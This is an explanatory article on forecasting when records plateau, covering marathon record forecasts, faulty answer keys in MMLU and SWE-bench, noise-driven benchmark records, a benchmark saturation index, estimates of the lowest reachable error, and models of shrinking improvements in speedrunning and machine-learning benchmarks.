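| Forecast | Data | When the marathon would fall below two hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significance, 2014 | Annual bests and records since 1988 | 2030–2037 for the annual best, perhaps a few years earlier for the record |
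| Downey, before October 2023 | Records since 1970 | 2031–2041 |
| Downey, October 2023 | Records since 1970 | 2027–2039 |
| Downey, October 2023 | Records since 1998 | 2027–2037 |

Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London on 26 April 2026, as World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) confirms, and took 65 seconds off the previous record. Yomif Kejelcha also finished in under two hours, and Jacob Kiplimo, who came third, also beat the old record. This was earlier than every range in the table. Downey's last two forecasts missed by less than a year, and Downey had said the early end of the range was more likely. The 2014 forecast of the record is hard to score because "a few years" before 2030 could include 2026.

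These four forecasts use largely the same records, so their shared error counts as about one surprise. The forecasts also depended heavily on the starting year. A straight line through only the records of September 2014 (2:02:57) and October 2023 (2:00:35) would have reached two hours in early 2026, close to the actual date. But a forecaster in 2023 would have had little reason to prefer two points to fifty years of data.

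Using near-misses as well as records eases the shortage of data but does not determine which trend to use. In *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?* (2026), Abigail Mabe and Smith asked whether Ruth Chepngetich's 2:09:56 in Chicago in 2024 was too fast to be credible. They took the ten best women's times from each Chicago race since 1998 (there was no race in 2020) and used only the results from before 2024 to calculate the chance of a winning time under 2:10 that year.

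With one straight-line trend, the chance of a winning time under 2:10 was 1.1%. With a trend that could change slope in 2016, just before Nike introduced its Vaporfly racing shoes, it was 25%, which Mabe and Smith suspected might be too high. The probability that the best possible time was below 2:10 was 3.4% with a single trend and 98.3% with a change in 2016. Mabe and Smith found strong evidence that the trend had changed, but less evidence about when. Moving the change to 2013 lowered the chance of a winning time under 2:10 from 25% to 7%. They saw no statistical reason to dispute Chepngetich's record, which still stands despite her doping ban in 2025 because she set it before the positive test.

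## What it means for a benchmark to plateau

A plateau is a period in which the record hardly moves. The cause can't be determined from the record progression alone, and there are at least four possibilities. The record may have reached the irreducible error, the error rate that no system could get below. Wrong answer keys or faulty tests may be lowering the scores of good systems. The best systems may differ by less than the measurement noise, so whether a new one takes the record depends on luck. Or progress may have stopped because researchers have run out of ideas or moved on to another benchmark.

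How scores change after a plateau depends on which of these causes produced it. No amount of work will lower the irreducible error, but someone can correct a faulty answer key in a few weeks. Noise will produce small records for as long as people keep submitting systems. A stall caused by a lack of ideas or interest can end at any time.

The shape of a record curve doesn't show why it flattened. Ott and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 1,079 record curves from 654 benchmarks by shape. In one group of 378, the record rose early and then flattened, which they say could reflect a ceiling, a lack of technical progress or a lack of research interest. Another 241 curves were flat at first and rose sharply later.

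### Unpredictable answers and faulty tests

The irreducible error is above zero if the information given to a system doesn't fully determine the answer. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, use the extreme case of predicting a fair coin, where no method can have a true accuracy above 50%. Most questions put to language models are supposed to have a definite answer, so a ceiling below 100% is more likely to come from mistakes in the test. People can look for these mistakes directly instead of inferring a ceiling from the scores.

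*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, contain errors. In its sample of virology questions, 57% contained errors, and 33% had a wrong answer marked as correct. If a perfect system lost every faulty question, it would score 93.5%. The real ceiling is probably a little higher, because a system can still pick the marked answer when a question is unclear or has two right answers.

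The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A system receives the code and a description of a problem, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were responsible for the slow progress, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

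Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they examined (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark). In one task, the tests call a new function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate repairs, but the description asks for only one.

If no system could pass any of those 82 tasks, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, according to the reference page *SWE-bench*. It failed about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible.

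A system can pass a flawed task if it has already seen the solution. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Anthropic argues that such exposure does not explain the jump to 93.9%. A strong programmer can also sometimes guess what an overly strict test requires, and the auditors may have been too pessimistic about some tasks. Whatever the explanation, a forecaster who had treated 83.6% as a hard limit would have been wrong by more than ten points.

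OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. If all of these were impossible, the ceiling would be about 70%, but the record had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests check too little to reject incomplete solutions. This was the label human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Repairing them would lower scores, so a corrected benchmark could have a lower record.

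The test procedure can also hold scores down. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software that models use to work on SWE-bench Verified, along with the limits on how much text they can process. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that key models scored significantly higher when retested.

### Records produced by noise

Suppose ten systems each have a true accuracy of 90%, meaning each would correctly answer 90% of an endless supply of similar questions. On a benchmark with 500 questions, the standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.34 percentage points. If the systems make their mistakes independently, the best of the ten scores is on average about one and a half standard errors above 90%, or about 92%.

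This is the fixed-distribution model again, with measurement noise as the attempt distribution. If researchers tested the ten systems one after another, the record would typically rise about two points even though all ten were equally good. With a hundred equally good systems, it would reach a little over 93%.

Real systems often fail on the same questions, which keeps their scores closer together. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 equally good classifiers with a true accuracy of 90% on a test of 3,000 items. The expected best score was 91.7% when the classifiers' mistakes were independent and 91.4% when the mistakes were correlated, with the correlation based on the similarity of ImageNet models.

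A lucky record can also prolong a plateau by hiding real progress. In the same simulation, with independent mistakes, Møllersen and Holsbø added a new system with a true accuracy of about 91.1%, more than a point better than any earlier system. It had only a 10% chance of reaching 91.7%, so the record progression would usually leave it out.

Møllersen and Holsbø also looked at contests on Kaggle. In one, 3,558 teams predicted people's obesity risk in 13,840 test cases, and the best score was 91.16%. They estimate that the best classifier's true accuracy was about 90.5%, and around a quarter of the teams scored above that on the test. Their correction is rough, and in their simulations it removed only part of the bias. In a contest to recognise diseases of cassava leaves, the top score was 91.32% and the next 90.43% on about 15,000 images, a lead large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation.

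A forecast of the published record should count lucky records, because they raise the published number, but a forecast of how well systems will do on new questions should exclude them. Luck can carry a record past the irreducible limit, which applies only to true accuracy. For example, if 1,000 classifiers each predict 20 coin flips, there is an 18% chance that at least one gets 90% or more of the flips right.

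### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures how many benchmarks can no longer separate the best systems. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the top systems are indistinguishable but the ceiling may be far away, the benchmark is stagnated. Systems need not match human performance for a benchmark to be saturated, and a benchmark may still separate systems that all do better than people.

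To put a number on this, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, both as fractions, and the number of test items n. They then calculate:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, and R is the gap measured in standard errors. The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

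Unusually, they replace the number of items, n, in the textbook standard error formula with n^0.5, which they call the effective sample size, so 10,000 items count as only 100. They chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using n would have given the largest ones tiny standard errors. There is a reasonable argument for some such adjustment, since adding items doesn't remove differences caused by prompts or testing software. But they did not derive the square root from any measurement of those differences.

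The choice between effective and raw sample size has a large effect on the index. Suppose the best score is 91%, the fifth-best is 89%, and the test has 10,000 items. With the effective sample size, the standard error is 4.2 points, R is 0.47 and the index is 0.80, which counts as high saturation. With the raw size, the standard error is 0.42 points, R is 4.7 and the index is almost zero. The table repeats the comparison for the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as examples. The last column can be calculated from their published figures, because switching to the raw size raises the index to the power √n.

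| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index with n^0.5 | Index with n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | practically 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | practically 0 |

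Neither column is satisfactory. The top five systems on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all score at least 98.2%, so an index of 0.14 seems far too low. The effective sample size implies an implausible amount of noise on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. By the usual 95% test, two scores are indistinguishable if R is below 1.96, which corresponds to an index above 0.02. An index of 0.22 therefore implies that systems 11.4 points apart can't be told apart on 2,500 questions, although Akhtar and colleagues themselves classify this benchmark as having low saturation and discriminating strongly between systems.

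Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. These counts depend on the formula. In the study's own check, using the raw sample size barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

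The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The true ceiling is usually unknown, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in its place, which puts the best system at the ceiling by definition. They point out that the index can be high when scores are low, so a high index does not mean systems have mastered the task. LiveBench, for example, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated rather than saturated.

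The standard error formula assumes that a score is an average over a fixed set of items, such as the share of correct answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) extends the index to seven writing benchmarks. Stories have no answer key, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that judges' scores need their own estimate of uncertainty.

### Age, test size and private data

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for benchmark properties associated with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, calls it suggestive rather than evidence of a law of ageing. In a regression on all the properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects.

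These results compare different benchmarks at one point in time, so they don't show how quickly any single benchmark saturates. They may also understate the effect of age, because Akhtar and colleagues included only benchmarks with reasonably current results. This excluded old benchmarks that developers had abandoned, some of them probably because they were saturated.

Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the index falls as the number of items grows, even when scores stay the same. With scores of 91% and 89%, the index is 0.98 for a test of 100 items and 0.80 for a test of 10,000. More items help to separate systems, so the advice to build larger tests is sound. But the correlation between test size and saturation doesn't show that records on larger tests keep rising for longer.

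Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping the test data private made no measurable difference to saturation, and they reject the hypothesis that it slows saturation. That conclusion is too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy halved the rate of saturation from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of finding at least two of the four saturated, which would look like no effect.

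Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as wrong answers or test questions that had leaked into training data. These benchmarks were saturated more often, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9 for the rest. Faults may cause systems' scores to bunch together, or people may have had longer to find faults in old tests.

### When developers stop reporting scores

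A record can also stay flat because nobody publishes results that would beat it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers reported no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for several leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Earlier models had already scored close to the maximum on both benchmarks. But a missing score doesn't prove saturation, since developers may also leave out a benchmark to save money or to make a model look better.

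A forecaster should check whether researchers kept trying to beat the record during the plateau, since only failed attempts are evidence of a limit. The yearly classification of benchmarks by Ott and colleagues doesn't show this, because it groups benchmarks that had new results but no new record with those that had no results at all.

### Saying which plateau is meant

A forecast that a benchmark will plateau next year can mean several things, and the forecaster has to choose one. "The record will rise by less than one point in twelve months" is easy to check, but it also comes true if developers lose interest in the benchmark. Requiring that at least ten new systems be tested in that period, for example, prevents this. "The top five systems will be statistically indistinguishable" can come true at 79% as easily as at 99%, and the forecaster must specify how to calculate the noise. "No system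 will ever exceed 95%" is a claim about a ceiling, which later results can refute but never confirm. A corrected answer key could also make it false.

The questions that systems still get wrong help identify why a benchmark has plateaued. If the best systems all fail the same few questions, those questions are either faulty or very hard, and experts can check which, as OpenAI's reviewers did. If each system fails different questions, the answer key is probably not limiting their scores, since at least one system has passed nearly every question. Few record progressions include results for individual questions, so this evidence has to come from the developers or whoever runs the benchmark.

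Repairs to a benchmark also make it harder to fit a model to past records. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. Scores on the two sets are not comparable, so the record progression had to start again. Epoch AI has likewise shown only results from the new version in its main chart since its February 2026 upgrade.

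## Estimating the lowest reachable error

Reviewers can find a faulty answer key by reading the questions, but when the limit comes from the inputs, such as photographs too blurred to classify, forecasters usually have to infer it from the scores. Forecasters in athletics had the same problem decades earlier. Record times for the mile can't fall below zero, so they must converge on some value. Deakin (1967) discussed the practice of fitting a curve with a horizontal asymptote to these records and taking the asymptote as the limit. This method always produces a limit because the curve is chosen to have one, even when the data contain hardly any evidence of it.

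Downey and Slavitt tried to give the limit a margin of error. They estimated the limit from the scores in DrivenData's contests and from the gain they got by combining the best submissions, then merged the two estimates.

### A limit plus a random error

Their model for log loss, where lower is better, has three parameters:

score = limit + error, where log(error) is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ

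The limit is the same for every submission. Each submission's error is the extra loss caused by shortcomings of the model and its data, and it is always positive, so no submission reaches the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.05, the median error is 0.39 and σ is 0.7. Half of submissions score worse than 0.44. About one in six beats 0.24 and one in 44 beats 0.15, because each further standard deviation roughly halves the distance to the limit.

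Downey and Slavitt chose this shape because the logarithms of the scores in the bee contest were roughly normally distributed. Normally distributed logarithms are the special case in which the limit is zero, so the observation supports the model's general shape but is not evidence of a limit above zero.

DrivenData has the exact score of every submission, but the fit uses the exact score only if the submission set a record. All others enter the likelihood as "worse than the record", as do months without a new record when only the records are known. Here the censoring is deliberate. A team that uploads its predictions in the wrong order may get a terrible log loss, which is no evidence of how well anyone could do. Counting such scores in full would raise σ, and a larger σ also makes exceptionally good scores more common in the model. The drawback is that the fit also ignores the exact scores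 of submissions that came close to the record.

### Combining the best models

Combining submissions helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose one model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 on one photograph and 0.5 on another, while a second model does the reverse. Each has an average log loss of 0.40. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.7 on both photographs and lowers the log loss to 0.36. If the two models had given the same probabilities on each photograph, averaging would not have changed the loss.

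Each time a team set a record, Downey and Slavitt combined the two best submissions so far. On the last day of the bee contest, the combination was still substantially better than the best single model, which suggests that a longer contest would have produced more records. In Pover-T, a World Bank contest to predict from survey answers which households are poor, the combination was better than the best single model for the first few weeks, and the record continued to improve. By day 30 the gap had closed, and the record hardly improved afterwards.

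Anyone could submit the combination, so the lowest reachable error is no higher than the combination's error, luck aside. If combining entries reduces the error, at least that much improvement is still possible. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that little improvement remains, because models also agree when they miss the same patterns. Lipstein reports in *Meet the winners of the Pover-T Tests challenge* that the winning entries were already combinations, and that the first-placed team used nine models for one of the three countries. Merging two such entries may gain little even if an unfamiliar method would gain a lot.

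Combining produces a single number with no margin of error. Downey and Slavitt therefore used that number to choose a prior for the limit, then updated the prior using the submissions. They don't give the prior's width, although the results could depend heavily on it.

This model needs a careful prior because its likelihood has no maximum, as Hill pointed out in 1963. Suppose the best score is 0.12 and the proposed limit is 0.119999. The best submission's error is one millionth, far smaller than any other, so σ has to be large to allow for it. But the probability density at 0.12 includes the factor 1/error, which is a million. As the proposed limit approaches 0.12, this factor grows faster than the rest of the likelihood shrinks, so the best-fitting limit is always the current record. Censoring doesn't prevent this, because the probabilities of the failed submissions level off above zero.

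Hill recommended a Bayesian analysis with a prior that puts almost no probability right next to the best score. *On the consistency of the maximum likelihood estimator* (Wang and Flournoy, 2015) proves that the likelihood also has a lower, sensible peak whose location approaches the true parameters as data accumulate. The proof assumes many exact scores, but a contest has few. Even Pover-T's 6,000 or so submissions would yield only about nine records if they were draws from a fixed distribution. When combining the top models does not improve the score, a prior based on that result is centred on the current record, where Hill wanted almost no weight.

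### Ten competitions

To test the merged method, Downey and Slavitt fitted it to the first 28 days of ten competitions and compared its predictions with the rest of each competition. In eight competitions, the winning score fell inside the 90% interval for the limit. In seven, the later record progression fell inside the 90% interval for the forecast. They call these results promising but preliminary.

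If 90% intervals are right 90% of the time, the probability that eight or fewer out of ten contain the actual value is 0.26, and the probability that seven or fewer do is 0.07. Neither result would be very surprising from a well-calibrated method. But seven out of ten is also compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate anywhere between 35% and 93%, so ten cases give little evidence about calibration.

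The eight successes are also hard to interpret because, in this model, the winning score is always worse than the limit. If a contest ended with a lot of room for improvement, an accurate interval for the limit would lie entirely below the winning log loss and count as a failure. Even a perfect method therefore need not have a success rate of 90%.

Comparing a forecast with the later progression is a proper test, although the share of progressions that should stay inside the interval is also uncertain. If the interval covers 90% of the simulated records on each individual day, an entire progression will stay inside it less than 90% of the time, so seven out of ten progressions staying inside might be about right.

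Pover-T was one of the successes. After 28 days the fitted model implied modest room for improvement, only part of which was likely to be achieved before the deadline. The record then improved somewhat faster than the median forecast, along the edge of the 50% interval, and the winning score was close to the posterior median for the limit. That median was an excellent forecast of the winning score but a less impressive estimate of the limit, because about half of the posterior probability had been on limits that the winner beat.

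The method failed on Hakuna Ma-Data, a contest to identify animals in photographs taken by automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The fit implied little room for improvement, but the record soon fell below both intervals. Downey and Slavitt suggest that there were too few submissions in the first 28 days. Lipstein and Dorne, in *Meet the winners of the Hakuna Ma-Data Challenge*, count 550 submissions in two months, less than a tenth of Pover-T's total.

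A shortage of data should have made the intervals wider, though, and these were too narrow. One possible reason is that the few early entries resembled each other, so that combining them gained little and the prior put too much probability on a nearby limit. Another is that later attempts differed from earlier ones. The winning team reported joining "really late", so its submissions can't have been among those of the first few weeks. More early data would help with the first problem but not the second, because the model assumes that later submissions come from the same distribution as earlier ones.

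### Different limits, same records

Even when all the assumptions hold, records contain little information about the limit. The table shows two versions of Downey and Slavitt's model. One has a limit of zero, a median error of 0.40 and a σ of 0.5. The other is the earlier example, with a limit of 0.05, a median error of 0.39 and a σ of 0.7. Each entry is the median record after the given number of submissions.

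| Submissions | Record if the limit is 0 | Record if the limit is 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.266 | 0.270 |
| 10 | 0.189 | 0.187 |
| 30 | 0.147 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 0.117 | 0.120 |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 0.092 |
| 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.077 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.036 | 0.063 |

From 3 to 100 submissions, the two curves never differ by more than 0.005. The larger σ in the second version makes very small errors more common, which offsets the higher limit. Chance variation is much larger than the difference between the curves, so nobody could tell from one contest which version was true. With a limit of zero, half of all contests would have a record between about 0.10 and 0.13 after 100 submissions.

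The choice between the two versions hardly affects short forecasts. If the record is 0.12, the next submission has a 0.8% chance of beating it in the first version and a 0.7% chance in the second. The choice matters a great deal for estimating where progress stops, because a log loss of zero, unlike 0.05, means perfect prediction. The gap between the two versions' records widens so slowly that after a million submissions it is still only about half the gap between their limits.

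Scaling-law researchers have the same difficulty, even with much better data. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. It usually consists of a constant, the irreducible loss, plus terms that shrink as size and data grow. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared several independent fits, each based on 128 training runs. The fits agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of the constant differed greatly. The paper concludes that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to flatten.

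According to *Skaling* (2026), the irreducible loss is hard to estimate because changes in the other coefficients can compensate for errors in it. The paper avoids this problem by fitting the differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels out this constant, and estimating the constant afterwards. For predictions far beyond the data, this reduced the standard formula's error from 2.46% to 0.79% on one dataset and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. Omitting the constant altogether does not solve the problem, since doing so for six models in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) changed the estimated rate of improvement by nearly a factor of two. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that if several sets of parameters fit equally well, the fitting software determines which set is chosen.

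In running, an estimate of the best possible time can depend much more on the starting year of the data than a forecast for the next race does. When Mabe and Smith fitted their single trend to the Chicago results starting in 2008 instead of 1998, the probability that the best possible women's time was below 2:10 rose from 3.4% to 48%, while the probability of a winning time below 2:10 in 2024 rose only from 1.1% to 6.3%.

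### What the limit depends on

The lowest reachable error depends on the information the system is given. In the penguin study that interested Downey and Slavitt, a simple statistical model identified the sex of 89–94% of penguins from measurements such as body mass and beak size. The researchers already knew the sex of every bird from its DNA, including the 6–11% the model missed, so the limit applies only to predictions from body measurements.

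Downey and Slavitt also imagine a species for which accuracy rises from 60% to 65% with a better algorithm and then to 70% with an additional measurement. They treat both gains as signs that accuracy is still some way below the maximum. But the better algorithm only brings accuracy closer to the existing limit, whereas the new measurement can raise the limit.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, separate these effects. They divide the error of a prediction into four parts:

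- error because the model has not learned the best possible rule
- error from poor measurement of the outcome
- error from missing or poorly measured inputs
- randomness that no information could remove

Better data would also reduce the second and third parts, although people often call everything beyond the first irreducible. Even the random part depends on how the researcher defines the outcome. For example, it is easier to predict someone's vote at the next election than three elections ahead, and predicting whether someone will have a child is a different task from predicting when.

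Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can know how close a prediction is to its ceiling, because nobody knows what data will become available. This is convincing for their main subject, predicting people's lives, where a new register or survey can add information at any time. The argument is weaker for a benchmark with fixed inputs, such as a set of photographs. The photographs will never contain more information than they do now, so it makes sense to ask what error rate the best conceivable system would have in classifying them. Statisticians call this rate the Bayes error.

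A record can approach a limit other than the Bayes error. If every team trains on the same official data, the record may flatten at the lowest error that this training set allows, and a team that adds its own data can go below it. Similarly, a limit estimated from systems without web search does not apply to a system that is allowed to search, because that system has more information than the question contains. A forecast of a limit should therefore specify the inputs, training data and tools it assumes.

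ImageNet shows how much of an apparent limit can be temporary. The task was still to categorize photographs when accuracy passed 90%, so the Bayes error can't have been much above 10% in 2017, and about half of that year's 20% error was reducible. Downey and Slavitt did not fit their model to this history, so it is unknown whether a forecast made in 2017 would have allowed for 90% accuracy. They would also have had to adapt the model, since a lognormal error has no maximum and an error rate can't exceed 100%.

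### Limits estimated without records

A forecaster can also estimate the Bayes error from the data alone, without any record progression. Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Art of Misclassification* by comparing the labels of similar cases. If 12 of the 16 cases most similar to a given photograph are honey bees and four are bumblebees, a classifier that can't tell these cases apart will be right at most 75% of the time. Their measure is based on entropy, which quantifies uncertainty, but the version they calculate simplifies to the average share of the most common label among each case's neighbours.

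The estimate depends on the number of neighbours. With a single neighbour, the most common label always has a share of 100%, so every problem looks perfectly solvable. If the neighbourhood is the whole dataset, the estimate is the share of the most common label overall. On real data, Franco and colleagues used between 6 and 32 neighbours. If the labels were coin flips, the more common label would have an average share of 66% among 6 neighbours and 57% among 32, although no classifier can do better than 50%.

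The estimated accuracy limit can also be too low. Franco and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of four ordinary classifiers on a range of real datasets. It was usually close to the best classifier's accuracy, but on several datasets classifiers exceeded this supposed upper bound. One of these datasets rates cars on six attributes, and a fixed rule determines every label, so the true limit is 100%. The estimate was well below that because the dataset is small and many cars' nearest neighbours belong to a different category. The method also had problems with handwritten digits, since a 1 and a 7 can be close together when compared pixel by pixel. In tests on artificial data, the estimates tracked the accuracy of neural networks well with 4 or 8 categories but became worse with more.

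Another method uses soft labels, which give a probability for each category instead of a single answer. If experts consider a photograph 70% likely to show a honey bee, and they are right about that, the best possible classifier will be wrong on 30% of such photographs. Averaging this error rate over all cases gives the Bayes error, without needing the photographs. But *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) warns that using soft labels directly can make the estimate unreasonably high. Both methods also need categories that many cases share, so they can't supply a limit for a benchmark such as SWE-bench, where every programming task has its own solution.

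## How large the next improvement will be

Improvements shrink as records approach a limit, so the sizes of past improvements also provide some evidence about limits. Erdil and Sevilla modelled the size of each improvement as a function of how many records came before it. Their equation forecasts the next improvement, and its slope determines whether the records would converge on a floor.

### Speedrunning

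Erdil and Sevilla took the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com in October 2022 and used the 25 speedrunning categories with at least 50 world records. They averaged the improvements over all categories and plotted them against record number, with both axes logarithmic, and the points lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot indicates a power law, in which each doubling of the record number shrinks the typical improvement by the same factor.

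If R(t) is the time of the t-th record in a category, their equation is:

log log(R(t)/R(t+1)) = α + β log t + random error

The inner logarithm measures the proportional improvement. A fall from 600 to 594 seconds gives 0.01, or about 1%. Undoing the outer logarithm gives a median improvement of e^α × t^β, so α sets the size of the first improvement and β sets how quickly later ones shrink.

The equation is a random-effects model, with each category's α and β drawn from normal distributions that all categories share. The fewer records a category has, the less its coefficients depend on its own history and the closer they are to the average across categories.

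Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category. The average intercept was −2.029 and the average slope −1.297, so the first record typically falls by 12% and the tenth by 0.7%. They then predicted the 1,481 improvements that followed and compared the errors with those of three other methods.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
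| No change | 3.332% | 0.768% |
| Moving average of past improvements | 3.319% | 0.678% |
| Same equation, fitted to each category separately | 3.221% | 0.615% |
| Random-effects model | 3.203% | 0.591% |

The random-effects model lowers the mean absolute error by 23% but the root-mean-square error by only 4%, because a few very large improvements that none of the methods predicted dominate the root-mean-square error. The model's advantage over the no-change baseline is small but reliable, since it does better in almost every case. Its advantage over the moving average could be due to chance (p = 0.15). However, that comparison favored the moving average, which used the decay rate that worked best in hindsight and every record up to the one it was predicting, while the random-effects model used only the first ten records.

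Sharing information between categories helps most when the series are short. With only three records per category to learn from, the random-effects model had a root-mean-square error of 3.29%, compared with 3.54% for separate fits and 3.55% for predicting no change. With thirty records, separate fits were slightly better, but most benchmarks have closer to three.

### The benchmark version

For machine learning, Erdil and Sevilla used results on Papers with Code up to November 2021, keeping measures that run from 0% to 100%, such as accuracy. They mention a minimum of eight records per benchmark, but that can't describe the final dataset, which has 1,552 improvements across 435 benchmarks. With at least eight records, each benchmark would have at least seven improvements, for a total of at least 3,045.

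They fitted the model to the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, holding back the last improvement in each. The equation is the same except that it measures an improvement as a fall in the log-odds of error:

log(log-odds of record t − log-odds of record t+1) = α + β log t + random error

Each benchmark has its own intercept, but Erdil and Sevilla used one slope for all of them because letting it vary made no difference to the model's performance and made the fitting software less stable. The average intercept is −1.545. The slope is −0.573, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.686 to −0.460.

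| Record to beat | Median improvement in log-odds | Effect on an error rate of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0.213 | Falls to 16.8% |
| 5th | 0.085 | Falls to 18.7% |
| 10th | 0.057 | Falls to 19.1% |

Ten median improvements, starting with the first, add up to 0.98 and reduce an error rate of 20% to about 8.6%. A real series of ten would usually lower the error rate further. The random error in the equation is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so an improvement three times the median is as likely as one a third of the median. The large improvements exceed the median by more than the small ones fall short of it, which makes the average improvement about 1.8 times the median. In a simulation from the fitted equation, half of the series would have an error rate below roughly 5% after ten improvements.

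The invented benchmark, with records of 30%, 24%, 20% and 18%, shows how the model combines a benchmark's own history with that of other benchmarks. Its three improvements are 0.31, 0.23 and 0.13 in log-odds, on average about 39% larger than the median for a typical benchmark. The typical fourth improvement is 0.096, which would take the record from 18% to 16.6%. A forecast based only on the benchmark's own history would put the fourth improvement at 0.134 and the record at 16.1%. With the variances that Erdil and Sevilla estimated, the benchmark's own three improvements get about a third of the weight, and the forecast is 16.5%. The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between these forecasts, with about two-thirds of the probability lying between 13.6% and 17.5%.

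### What the test on hidden improvements shows

Erdil and Sevilla used the fitted model to predict the 254 improvements they had held back. They also tried a version with exponential decay, in which each improvement is typically a fixed fraction of the one before.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 24.04% | 16.9% |
| Exponential decay | 17.3% | 10.8% |
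| Power-law decay | 16.93% | 10.61% |

The paper doesn't specify what these are percentages of. They are probably hundredths of a log-odds unit, because the fitted equation implies the hidden improvements average about 0.17.

The test contained only improvements, so the no-change baseline was bound to lose. A forecast that always predicts the same positive amount would be a fairer comparison. The paper doesn't include one, but the error of the best such forecast can be calculated from the table. The baseline's mean absolute error, 16.9%, is the average improvement. Always predicting that average would have given a root-mean-square error of √(24.04² − 16.9²), or 17.1%.

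Predicting the average improvement every time is more accurate than exponential decay and only slightly less accurate than the power law. Nobody could have known that average in advance, and the average of earlier improvements would have been too high, because earlier improvements were larger. Still, most of the gain over the baseline seems to come from predicting an improvement of about the right size, and little of it from knowing how improvements shrink. In speedrunning, the same calculation gives an error of 3.24% for the constant forecast and 3.20% for the random-effects model. The power law may have a clearer lead in mean absolute error, but the published figures are not enough to calculate that for the constant forecast.

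### Power law or exponential decay

The two versions of the model had nearly equal errors. Erdil and Sevilla write that the comparison is too noisy to say which is better, but also that the small differences are statistically significant because both versions do worse on the same cases. They conclude that benchmark improvements clearly diminish, but that they can't tell from their data whether the improvements follow a power law.

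The table compares the fitted power law with an exponential curve chosen to give the same first and fourth improvements. Most series end before the two curves separate.

| | Power law | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st improvement (log-odds) | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| 2nd improvement | 0.143 | 0.164 |
| 3rd improvement | 0.114 | 0.126 |
| 4th improvement | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 10th improvement | 0.057 | 0.020 |
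| Error rate after 10 median improvements, starting from 20% | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| Error rate after 100 | 1.0% | 9.1% |

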